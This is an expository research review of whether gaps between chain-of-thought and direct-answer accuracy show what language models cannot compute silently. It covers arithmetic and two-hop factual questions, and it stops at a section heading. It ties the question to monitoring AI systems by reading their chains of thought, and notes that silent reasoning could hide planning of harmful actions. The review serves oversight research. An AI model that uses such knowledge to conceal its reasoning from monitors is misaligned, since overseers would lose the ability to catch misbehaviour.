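# Accuracy With and Without Chain of Thought as Evidence of What Language Models Cannot Do Silently

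## How the gap is measured and what it would take to show necessity

A large language model, a program that continues a text, can write out its working before answering a question or give the answer at once. Researchers call the written working a chain of thought, and an answer without it a direct answer. Accuracy often differs a great deal between the two. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave 800 grade-school word problems to Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model solved 94% of them with a chain of thought and 40% without.

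The accuracy gap is the difference between the two scores, here 54 points. The gap alone does not show that the model cannot do the task silently, that is, by combining several steps in its internal activations without writing any of them down (latent reasoning). The model may also fail a direct question because nobody trained or prompted it to answer that way, or because it lacks a fact, and the gap can look the same in each case. Safety researchers have a practical reason to tell these cases apart. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can catch misbehaviour by reading chains of thought, and that the case for this is strongest for tasks a model cannot complete without one.

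### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings that may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the ones below it and can also use earlier tokens in the text. The numbers inside the stack are the model's activations. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one token. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model from Meta, has 32.

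Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 5 cannot use a result from layer 20. This limits calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. A layer can do many operations in parallel, so a problem that splits into independent pieces may need few layers, but a long enough sequence of dependent steps will need more layers than the model has.

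Writing tokens gets around this limit. After each forward pass, the software adds the new token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the first layer. To compute 17 × 24, for example, a model can write "17 × 20 = 340". It then has 340 as input on every later pass and can use all its layers for the next step, 17 × 4 = 68, and again for the sum, 408. A model that must answer at once has to do all these steps before it writes anything. As Korbak and colleagues point out, writing is the only way to get a result from a late layer back to an early one in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

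Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate an upper bound on how much sequential computation a model can do between one written token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from 4,490 elementary operations in a row for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest, where an elementary operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers inside the network. Experiments are needed to find out how many steps of a word problem a given model manages silently, because that number can't be derived from such a bound or from the more general theory of what transformers can compute.

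### What counts as a direct answer

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) defines a direct answer as a string that contains only the answer. That string may be several tokens long. A seven-digit number, for example, usually takes more than one token, so a model that gives one directly still makes more than one forward pass, and it can use the earlier digits when it produces the later ones. But it cannot write down an intermediate result and use it.

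Experimenters enforce this in different ways. Kurtulush told models to answer directly and cut off their output after 32 tokens, or 64 for competition problems, whose answers need some formatting. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) told models to give only the number and showed them ten solved examples in which only a number followed the problem. With Anthropic's models, he also began the reply himself with "Answer:" so that the answer had to come next.

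Many recent models have a "thinking" setting, which controls whether they write a separate block of reasoning before the reply. With the setting off, the model can still reason in the reply itself. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B both ways on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. With thinking on, the model scored 93% and wrote about 4,400 tokens per problem. With thinking off, it scored 83% but still wrote about 960 tokens per problem, and it used words like "wait" and "hmm" 646 times across its replies. The ten-point difference therefore does not measure the gap between reasoning in writing and answering directly.

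The true gap is probably far larger. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, also wrote 600 to 700 tokens per problem on MATH500, and Wang and colleagues report that it scored 60% in one comparison and 75% in another. When Kurtulush limited the same model to 64 tokens on competition problems from the larger MATH collection, it scored 17%. The comparison is rough because the problems were different, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points or more.

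### The accuracy gap

For one model and one set of questions, the formula is

accuracy gap = accuracy with chain of thought − direct-answer accuracy

Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question and scores 92% with a chain of thought and 31% without, a gap of 61 points. A model could score 25% by guessing at random, so some of that 31% is luck.

The usual correction assumes that the model really solves some share *k* of the questions and picks evenly among the options on the rest. With a guessing rate *g*, its accuracy *A* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, and solving for *k* gives

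*k* = (*A* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Corrected for guessing, the score with chain of thought becomes (0.92 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 89%, and the direct score becomes (0.31 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 8%, which leaves a gap of 81 points. The correction multiplies every gap on a four-option test by 4/3, so it never removes one. It mainly helps in interpreting the direct score. A better estimate is that the model solves about one in twelve questions silently, rather than the nearly one in three suggested by the uncorrected 31%. When the model has to produce a number or a name from scratch, guessing rarely succeeds, so the correction makes almost no difference.

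Real models do not guess evenly. *WearableQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about data from wearable health sensors, reports how often each model picked each answer letter. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, picked the same letter 51% of the time when it answered directly, where an even spread would be 10%, but its answers were close to evenly spread with a chain of thought. The formula still works for a model with a favourite letter if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. But if the favourite is right on 31% of the questions, a model that always picks it will score 31% without solving any of them. Partial knowledge also affects the estimate, because a model that can rule out one absurd option in four will guess right a third of the time, which is more than 31%. The corrected 8% is therefore an estimate that depends on how the test was built.

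### Necessity, usefulness and habit

A chain of thought is *necessary* for a model *M* on a task *T* at an accuracy level *a* if no prompt that rules out written reasoning gets *M* above *a* on *T*. In symbols,

max over *p* in *P* of *A*(*M*, *T*, *p*) ≤ *a*

where *P* is the set of all prompts that allow no written reasoning, and *A*(*M*, *T*, *p*) is the accuracy of the model on the task under prompt *p*.

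A claim that a model needs a chain of thought must specify the model, the task and the accuracy level. On the word problems above, Qwen-2.5-32B may need a chain of thought to exceed 60%, but it clearly doesn't need one to exceed 30%. The level must also be well below the model's accuracy with a chain of thought. Otherwise, a model that fails the task either way could satisfy the inequality, and that result would be uninformative.

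The inequality must hold for every prompt, but an experimenter tries only a few, and a single prompt that gets the model to succeed silently would refute it. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a task, changes the model's internal numbers and so produces a different model. If the fine-tuned model succeeds silently, the original may still need its chain of thought, but the reason is a lack of training, not too few layers.

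A chain of thought can improve accuracy even when the model mostly doesn't need it. In Kurtulush's tests, Qwen-2.5-7B went from 74% to 79% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects, when it reasoned first, so it answered most of the questions correctly either way. Written reasoning is sometimes only a habit that barely changes the score. Qwen-2.5-32B scored 94.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when it answered directly, and 95.2% with a chain of thought. Reasoning first can also lower accuracy. On a set of short programming tasks, the 7B model fell from 74% to 46% when it had to explain before writing the code. Kurtulush does not explain the drop, but notes that the "direct" condition allowed 256 tokens of code, so it was hardly silent.

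Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction between necessity and what they call the propensity to think out loud. The difference matters a lot for monitoring, because training or a new prompt can remove a habit of writing out reasoning, but a model that needs its chain of thought can't do the task without it. They add that existing tests of whether chains of thought are faithful do not separate necessity from propensity.

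### From a gap to necessity

To get from "this model scores much lower when it answers directly" to "this model cannot do the task silently", one needs four premises:

1. The model knows the parts. It has each fact, and can carry out each single step, that the task combines.
2. The direct score is the model's best. No other prompt without written reasoning would do noticeably better.
3. No shortcut inflates the direct score. The right answers come from doing the steps, and not from memory of the question or a good guess.
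4. The sample is large enough to bound the model's true direct accuracy from above.

The gap overstates the case for necessity if the model can't do one of the individual steps without writing. Writing can help with a single step, for instance by giving the model room to recall a fact or do an awkward sum. A gap that arises this way has nothing to do with chaining steps together. The remedy is to test each step on its own, as a direct question.

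Kurtulush sorted word problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection, by the number of calculation steps in the solution, which allows something close to such a test. The figures are for Qwen-2.5-32B.

| Calculation steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| Number of problems | 48 | 444 | 294 | 14 |

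Kurtulush stresses that accuracy without chain of thought falls from 54% to 18%, while accuracy with it hardly changes. This is what one would expect of a model that runs out of room for sequential steps. The first column deserves as much attention, because the gap is already 44 points on problems with a single calculation, where there is almost nothing to chain. Some of the overall gap must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from turning the story into a sum or from an unfamiliar demand to answer at once.

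Sprague and colleagues tried to separate planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write a short program as a plan for each word problem, then answer directly from the plan. On many of the datasets and models they tried, the plan alone did not account for most of the accuracy gained from chain of thought. The models did better when they traced the plan step by step in writing, and better still, in most settings, when ordinary software ran the program. In those cases, the models could often plan a solution but failed to carry it out silently.

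A direct score that is not the model's best also makes chain of thought look more necessary than it is. Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, on 907 fairly easy competition problems, and it solved 45% of them without written reasoning. When he repeated the problem five times in the prompt, it solved 51%. Filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300 placed before the answer, had a similar effect. On generated arithmetic expressions, ten copies of the problem raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 68%, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, gained nothing. With reasoning allowed, Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the competition problems, still about 40 points more than it solved with repetition alone. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the first run that the model could not exceed 45% without written reasoning, and that run alone could not have revealed the error.

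In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adjusted a model's activations once, just before it began to answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for a chain of thought. This does not refute a claim of necessity as defined above, because an adjustment to the activations is not a prompt and the model still wrote a short text, about a tenth as long as its chain of thought. The researchers also built each adjustment for its own question, using knowledge of which states had led to the right answer, and this could have helped the model a good deal. Still, the result makes it hard to treat an ordinary direct score as the limit of what such a model could do with so little text.

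Scoring errors can also inflate the gap. In an early draft, Kurtulush reported that Qwen-2.5-32B had a larger gap on programming tasks than in mathematics, where its gaps were about 55 points. After he fixed the code that extracts answers, the programming gap fell to 23 points.

No experiment can establish that a model's score without chain of thought is the best possible. The claim that it is gains support as people try other prompts, more examples and fine-tuning and fail to raise the score.

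Shortcuts instead raise the direct score, which shrinks the gap and hides the model's inability to do the steps silently. When Greenblatt looked for test problems, he found that Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90% directly on several well-known sets of competition problems, and that its success was unrelated to their difficulty. A model that was solving the problems would do worse on the hard ones, so he concluded that it had probably memorised the answers, and he built his own set from more obscure sources. In factual questions, the shortcut is often an association between the subject of the question and the final answer that skips the fact connecting them. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed questions open to such associations.

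Another test is to change the surface details of the questions, as Kurtulush did by repeating the word problems with new names and numbers. The gap stayed large for all three models he tested, and he takes this as evidence that memory does not explain it. That seems right, but the 32B model's direct score dropped from 40% to 30% while its chain-of-thought score dropped only from 94% to 90%. We would expect this pattern if the model had relied on memory for some of its direct answers to the original problems. In that case, memory had, if anything, narrowed the original gap.

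A small sample can make the direct score too high or too low, and a score that is too low can falsely support a claim of necessity. In the invented test with a direct score of 31%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 41% if there were 100 questions. Corrected for guessing, the upper end is 21%, so the model might be solving one question in five silently. With 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to between 28% and 34%, and the corrected upper end falls to 12%. A claim of necessity should quote this upper end rather than the score itself. Even a model that gets none of 100 open questions right could have a true accuracy of about 3%. In the table above, the 7.1% for the longest word problems is one right answer out of 14.

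### Where the gaps appear

In the fullest survey of accuracy gaps, now two years old, Sprague and colleagues went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, which made 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gap was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as following an algorithm or tracking objects, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks combined, models averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

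The survey's own experiments covered 14 models and 20 datasets. Chain of thought raised accuracy by as much as 67 points on GSM8K and 42 on MATH, but by little or nothing on questions of common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where either the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. Adding solved examples to the prompts changed little, which is some evidence that the direct scores did not depend on one wording. These averages measure how useful a chain of thought is, but they do not show that it is necessary, because the survey did not check whether each model could answer the parts of a question separately or could have scored higher without writing out its reasoning.

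Kurtulush found the same division in a preregistered 2026 study, with gaps of 54 to 68 points in mathematics and 0 to 5 on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. But his three models, two Qwen-2.5 and one Llama 3.1, date from 2024, and there are only scattered tests of newer ones. Greenblatt's figures for Opus 4.5 show that a large gap in mathematics remained in late 2025. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text and found that a chain of thought did little for perception tasks and sometimes lowered accuracy, which also fits the division.

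The sensor questions in *WearableQA* fit this pattern less well. Chain of thought improved Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by up to 27 points on questions about a single signal and up to 14 on questions that combine several, while open-weight models gained two or three points on average. Hidden arithmetic in the questions might explain the large gains, but then the open-weight models should have gained more than they did. This one benchmark suggests that the kind of task does not fully determine the size of the gap for every model. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 survey at its full breadth on models from 2025 or 2026.

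## Arithmetic: multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication is a good place to look for a real limit on silent computation. The individual steps are times tables and small sums, which large language models know well. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and a guess at a seven- or eight-digit product is almost never right. An experimenter can also generate enough new questions to measure accuracy precisely. The only premise still in serious doubt is that the model's score without chain of thought is the best it can do silently.

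Researchers long treated multiplication as a standard example of what transformers can't do. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiplication and argued that they matched fragments of calculations from their training data instead of working through the steps. Those models are now several generations old, and some current ones multiply four-digit numbers directly with few mistakes.

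### The calculation, digit by digit

Take 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero. The first factor then has *a*₀ = 4, *a*₁ = 3, *a*₂ = 2 and *a*₃ = 1, and the second has *b*₀ = 8, *b*₁ = 7, *b*₂ = 6 and *b*₃ = 5. The product of *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ belongs in column *i* + *j* of the answer, and long multiplication does the following for each column *k*:

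*s*ₖ = sum of all *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*

*t*ₖ = *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁

*c*ₖ = last digit of *t*ₖ

*r*ₖ = *t*ₖ / 10, rounded down

Here *c*ₖ is the digit of the answer, *r*ₖ is the carry into the next column, and *t*ₖ is the running sum, which contains both. The units column has no carry coming in.

| Column | Partial products | Sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
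| Units | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Tens | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Thousands | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Hundred thousands | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Millions | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The hundreds digit comes from three products, 24 + 21 + 16 = 61, plus the carry of 5 from the tens. That carry depends on three more products, so the hundreds digit depends on six of the sixteen digit products. The thousands digit depends on ten, including those that determine its carry, and its column is the only one whose products use all eight digits of the two factors.

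The digits at either end of the product are easier to find than those in the middle. The units digit requires only multiplying the two numbers' units digits. The leading digits depend on carries from all the lower digits, but one can usually estimate them from the rough size of the answer, which doesn't work for the middle digits. 1234 × 5678 is an awkward case for estimation, because 1230 × 5680 is 6,986,400, which starts with a 6, while the exact product is 7,006,652.

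A network can compute each carry directly from the digit products in the lower columns, without waiting for the previous carry. If the units column totals 32 and the tens column totals 52, for example, the carry into the hundreds column is (32 + 10 × 52) / 100 = 5.52, rounded down to 5. The network can also compute all sixteen products at the same time, since none depends on another. Four-digit multiplication therefore takes few dependent steps, and the limit on sequential steps in a forward pass gives no reason to think that a model must write them out. The hard part is computing the carries precisely enough to round them correctly. A small error in 5.52 doesn't matter, but a small error in 5.99 can raise it to 6 and give the wrong digit.

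### Two networks with the same design

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on this task in two ways. Both networks had two layers, each with four attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions in the text. Both learned from the same 80,800 problems, about 0.1% of all possible pairs, and wrote their answers with the units digit first.

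One network was trained only on questions and answers. The researchers call this standard fine-tuning, although the network was trained from scratch. It got about 1% of the answers right and did not improve even after 60 passes through the data. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. Both networks got about 80% of the individual digits right, so their answers were not random guesses. A typical answer had one or two wrong digits out of eight.

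The other network first learned from problems with the working written out. For 1234 × 5678 the working multiplies the first factor by one digit of the second at a time and keeps a total in brackets:

9872 + 86380 (96252) + 740400 (836652) + 6170000

After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the written working, until only the question and the answer remained. This method, called implicit chain of thought, comes from earlier work by Deng and colleagues. The network has to keep producing the right answer as the written steps disappear, so it can gradually learn to do the calculation internally. Training had converged by the thirteenth pass, and the network then answered all 1,000 test problems correctly with no written steps, so its true accuracy is very likely above 99.6%. Memorization can't explain this result, because the network had seen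 so few of the possible pairs.

Bai and colleagues chose this case because four digits by four was the simplest multiplication on which ordinary training failed and the gradual method worked. The smallest network in which the gradual method worked had two layers with four heads. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Deng and colleagues also used the method to get over 50% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with no visible reasoning.

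### How the successful network finds the hundreds digit

A two-layer network can perform very few steps in sequence, so it spreads the work over positions in the text. As the network processes the question, its first layer pairs up digits and stores each pair at the current position. When the network outputs a digit, its second layer retrieves the pairs needed for that digit.

The network receives the digits of each factor from right to left, so 1234 × 5678 is entered as 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 8, 7, 6, 5. At the position of the 8, heads in the first layer retrieve the 2 and the 8, which gives 2 × 8 = 16. At the position of the 6, one head retrieves the 3 and the 7, for 21, and another retrieves the 4 and the 6, for 24. These are the three products in the hundreds column. For the carry, the first layer stores 3 × 8 and 4 × 7 at the position of the first answer digit. The researchers are less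 sure where 4 × 8 comes from, but the carry here is 5 with or without it. When the network predicts the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attend to these positions and combine the information stored there.

A head stores a weighted mix of two lists of numbers, one for each digit. Different pairs of digits give different mixes, so the mix determines the product. The working in the training data instead multiplied the whole of 1234 by one digit at a time, so the network learned its own method rather than silently carrying out the written steps.

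To support this account, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit moved. In the successful network, each digit of the question affected the answer digits that it should. In the other network, the early digits had too little effect on the middle of the answer. The researchers also tried to recover the running sum from the second layer's activations with a linear formula, and the errors were much smaller for the successful network. They inferred which pairs that network stores where from its attention patterns, averaged over 1,000 problems. They did not delete a stored product and check whether the matching digit then failed, which would have tested the mechanism more directly.

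### Where ordinary training stalls

The researchers also tracked the error on each digit during training. The ordinary network learned the units, the tens and the top digit almost at once, and the hundreds digit somewhat later. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. Their error levelled off even though they were the only remaining source of error and all further training went into them. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had settled into a solution that handles the easy digits but can't be improved by small adjustments.

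If the missing ingredient is the running sum, then teaching the network to compute it should be enough. They tested this by adding a second training target. Each of two heads in the second layer got a small linear readout *z*, which had to predict *t*ₖ whenever the network wrote digit *k*. Training then reduced

total loss = usual loss + λ × average of (*z*ₖ − *t*ₖ)²

where the usual loss measures errors in the written answer, the average runs over both heads and all eight digits, and λ sets the weight of the second target. For 1234 × 5678, the readouts have to produce 32, 55, 66, 66, 40, 20, 7 and 0. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy, and no chain of thought appeared at any point in its training.

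Both methods that worked gave the network information about intermediate results, either as text that was later removed or as numbers to predict. The network that failed had only the final answers to learn from. Its design was the same, so the difference of nearly 100 points in direct accuracy came from training, not the architecture. Someone who compared only the ordinary network with one that writes out its working would have found an equally large difference and might well have attributed it to the number of layers. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a news article about the research, comes close to this mistake. It attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information, but the failing network had that architecture and didn't learn to use it.

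Ordinary training doesn't always stall this badly. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) levelled off at 95%, though they count this as a failure. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that a six-layer network scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication even though it wrote out its partial products correctly. It failed on the last line, where it had to add as many as nine of them at once. The paper attributes this to the network's depth, but that explanation is hard to accept without testing other training methods, because a two-layer network can combine sixteen products. The failure also means that a chain of thought doesn't help much if it leaves the hardest step unwritten.

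### Is long-range dependency to blame?

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependency, meaning that a middle digit of the answer depends on many digits scattered through the question. They say models don't learn these connections through ordinary training. Wei (2026) disputes this explanation in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and asking for the answer in a fixed number of layers. Long multiplication as children learn it involves only neighbouring digits at each step.

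To show this, Wei laid out the products of two binary numbers on a grid, with *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ in row *i* and column *j*. He then trained a cellular automaton, a small network that updates each cell from its immediate neighbours, and applied it repeatedly. Values move diagonally until they reach the first column, where they add up and pass carries to the next row. For 5 × 7 this takes six steps. The automaton has 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of two to six bits. It multiplied correctly at every length Wei tested, up to 4,096 bits (well over a thousand digits) per factor. Five other networks, including three transformers and a Mamba network, which reads its input in sequence, were trained on the same grid. Each could predict a single step perfectly, but they gave wrong answers when they had to repeat the step on grids larger than those in training.

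Wei is right that distance isn't built into multiplication. Distance also can't be the whole difficulty for a transformer, because an attention head can reach any earlier position in one step. But his experiment differs from answering directly in three ways. The grid already contains the products of the single digits, so the automaton only has to add and carry. It learned from the correct next state at every stage, which again gave it information about intermediate results. And it needs about as many steps as the number has bits, each starting from the visible result of the last, which is closer to a chain of thought than to silent reasoning.

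So the automaton's success doesn't refute Bai and colleagues, who studied transformers that read digits in a line and answer directly. The two papers leave open what makes the middle digits hard to learn. It could be the distance between the relevant digits, or the number of products a network must combine before any of them helps it predict the answer. The extra training target would help in either case. One could distinguish these explanations by training an ordinary transformer to give the whole product from Wei's grid, at a fixed length, but neither paper does this.

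Wei's objection concerns numbers longer than those in training, so the dispute matters less to the question of necessity than it may seem. He grants that transformers have enough capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length, and he cites a 2024 study by Qiu and colleagues that raised accuracy on five-digit factors from 0% to 99.9% with changes such as reversing the order of the answer and starting with shorter numbers. None of this work shows that a transformer can learn a general method and carry it out silently at any length.

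### Direct answers from models of 2025 and 2026

Small networks trained on a single task show what the architecture allows, but whether a general language model can do the same depends on what it learned. The best recent figures come from Baherwani and colleagues, who gave 13 models the same 1,000 four-digit multiplications with reasoning turned off. The prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to give only the number. They also tested the models on nested arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99.

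| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5* | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 31.5% |
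| GLM-5 | 42.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2* | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | 12.4% |

For the models marked with an asterisk, the researchers could not start the reply with "Answer:", so they discarded any reply that contained reasoning. This may have inflated the scores, because models tend to reason on the harder problems. GPT-5.5's figures in particular call for some caution, because nobody outside OpenAI can check what the model does before its first visible token.

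That worry doesn't apply to Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that the researchers also ran on their own machines. Run locally, it scored 90.6% with ten examples and 0% with none. The examples can hardly have taught it to multiply, and more likely got it to answer in the required form. A researcher who had tried only the prompt without examples would have concluded that the model couldn't multiply silently at all. How a provider runs a model also matters, since the 99.3% in the table comes from an outside service and is nearly nine points higher than the local score with the same ten-example set-up.

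Because accuracy with a chain of thought can't exceed 100%, these scores also limit the accuracy gap on these problems to at most 28 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and one point for Qwen3.5-397B as the outside service ran it. The gap could be as large as 67 points for GPT-5.2, but a result from a single prompt is weak evidence that this model needs to write out its steps, because the prompt mattered so much for Qwen.

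Results for other lengths are less complete. Baherwani and colleagues state that most models solve over 90% of three-digit problems directly and that frontier models cannot solve five-digit problems without a chain of thought. They give no figures for five digits, and a fall from 99% to nearly zero with one more digit would be surprising. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025; updated June 2026), an informal test, goes up to nine digits and includes 1,234 × 5,678. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved every problem, but the test allowed models to write out their working, and some did, so it doesn't measure how well they answer directly.

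The decline in accuracy with longer numbers is clearer in small models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five open models with at most about 3 billion parameters. The prompt contained only the two numbers and an equals sign, and the models had ten tokens for the reply. Google's Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of two-digit by two-digit problems, 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit problems, and 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit problems. Qwen3.5-2B did better, solving 26.5% of the three-digit by three-digit problems. All these models are far larger than the two-layer network that multiplied four-digit numbers without an error, so a lack of size or depth can't explain their errors.

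A wrong answer can also contain a good deal of correct silent work. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit was off by an even number 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. It had apparently worked out whether the digit was odd or even, but not the digit itself. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, so it may be peculiar to how the Qwen models represent numbers. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) found that language models often got the first digit of a product right and the last one wrong, although the last digit needs only one entry from the times table. The models did better on the last digit when they were given the correct digits before it. A lack of room for sequential steps is therefore unlikely to explain the last-digit errors.

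Long additions raise a similar problem of precision. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell with length for every model without a code tool, and most made some errors at 20 digits. Many errors were wrong carries in columns where the digits add up to exactly 9 or 10, and these errors were roughly independent of each other. If a model gets each such carry wrong with probability *p*, its chance of getting a sum with *n* of them right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls with length even though no single step gets harder. The results are at best an upper limit on direct accuracy, because asking for only the answer doesn't stop a model such as GPT-5 from reasoning first. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually did, and made far fewer errors, so such tests need to rule out tools as well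 as written reasoning.

Most models find the nested expressions in the table harder than four-digit multiplication, even though the numbers are smaller. Qwen3.5-397B solved 99% of the multiplications and 19% of the expressions, and Kimi K2.5 solved 92% and 23%. Each operation in a nested expression needs the result of the previous one, whereas the partial products in a multiplication can be computed independently. That would explain the difference if these models can do only a few steps in sequence without chain of thought. But familiarity could also explain it, since four-digit multiplication is a common task that a model can learn as a whole, while each random expression is new. GPT-5.5's 99.8% on the expressions, if it was really achieved without chain of thought, would mean that a transformer can do five to seven such steps in sequence.

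## Chained questions about real facts

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" takes two lookups, one to find that John Lennon performed the song and another to find that he was married to Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop, so this is a two-hop question. John Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer. The second lookup can't start without his name, which makes the question more like the nested arithmetic expressions than like four-digit multiplication.

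Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) use this example in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* to explain why such a simple task matters. Models usually answer correctly if they may first write that the performer is John Lennon, but they often fail if they must name Yoko Ono immediately. If models could not silently take even two steps, the shortest possible chain, then more complicated reasoning, including the planning behind harmful actions, would probably have to appear in their chains of thought too.

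### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2023) gave the failure a name in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both single facts:

compositionality gap = (questions with both facts known and the two-hop answer wrong) / (questions with both facts known)

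Suppose a model attempts 100 two-hop questions. It can answer both single questions for 60 of them, and it answers 24 of those 60 two-hop questions correctly. Its compositionality gap is the share of the 60 that it gets wrong, which is 36/60, or 60%. The other 40 questions don't count because the model may have failed them for lack of a fact.

The compositionality gap therefore addresses one premise of any claim that a model needs a chain of thought, which is that the model knows the individual facts. Unlike the accuracy gap, it doesn't compare answers with and without a chain of thought. A model with a compositionality gap of 60% might do just as badly when it writes out its reasoning, so one needs both measures.

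Press and colleagues found a sizeable gap in several models. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that the gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, so size alone did not close it. Those models are now far behind the best ones, and a weakness in the questions made the models look better than they were.

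### How memory and guessing raise the score

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, illustrate the problem with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended reasoning is that she was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the games, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many documents mention her together with the United States. A model that has learned this association can answer correctly without working out the year. It could also ignore her name and guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

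To see how common such shortcuts might be, Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for the celebrities and answers from the questions in Press and colleagues' dataset. For 85% of the questions, at least one document contained both. This was true of every question in three of the 17 categories, including the one about the capital of the celebrity's country. One shared document doesn't prove that a model learned the association, but the search must also have missed some cases, because it covered only one collection and did not try every version of each name.

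The same model can also use both real two-hop reasoning and shortcuts. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), cited by Balesni and colleagues, traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both. A correct answer to one question is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached it.

### SOCRATES, a test designed to exclude shortcuts

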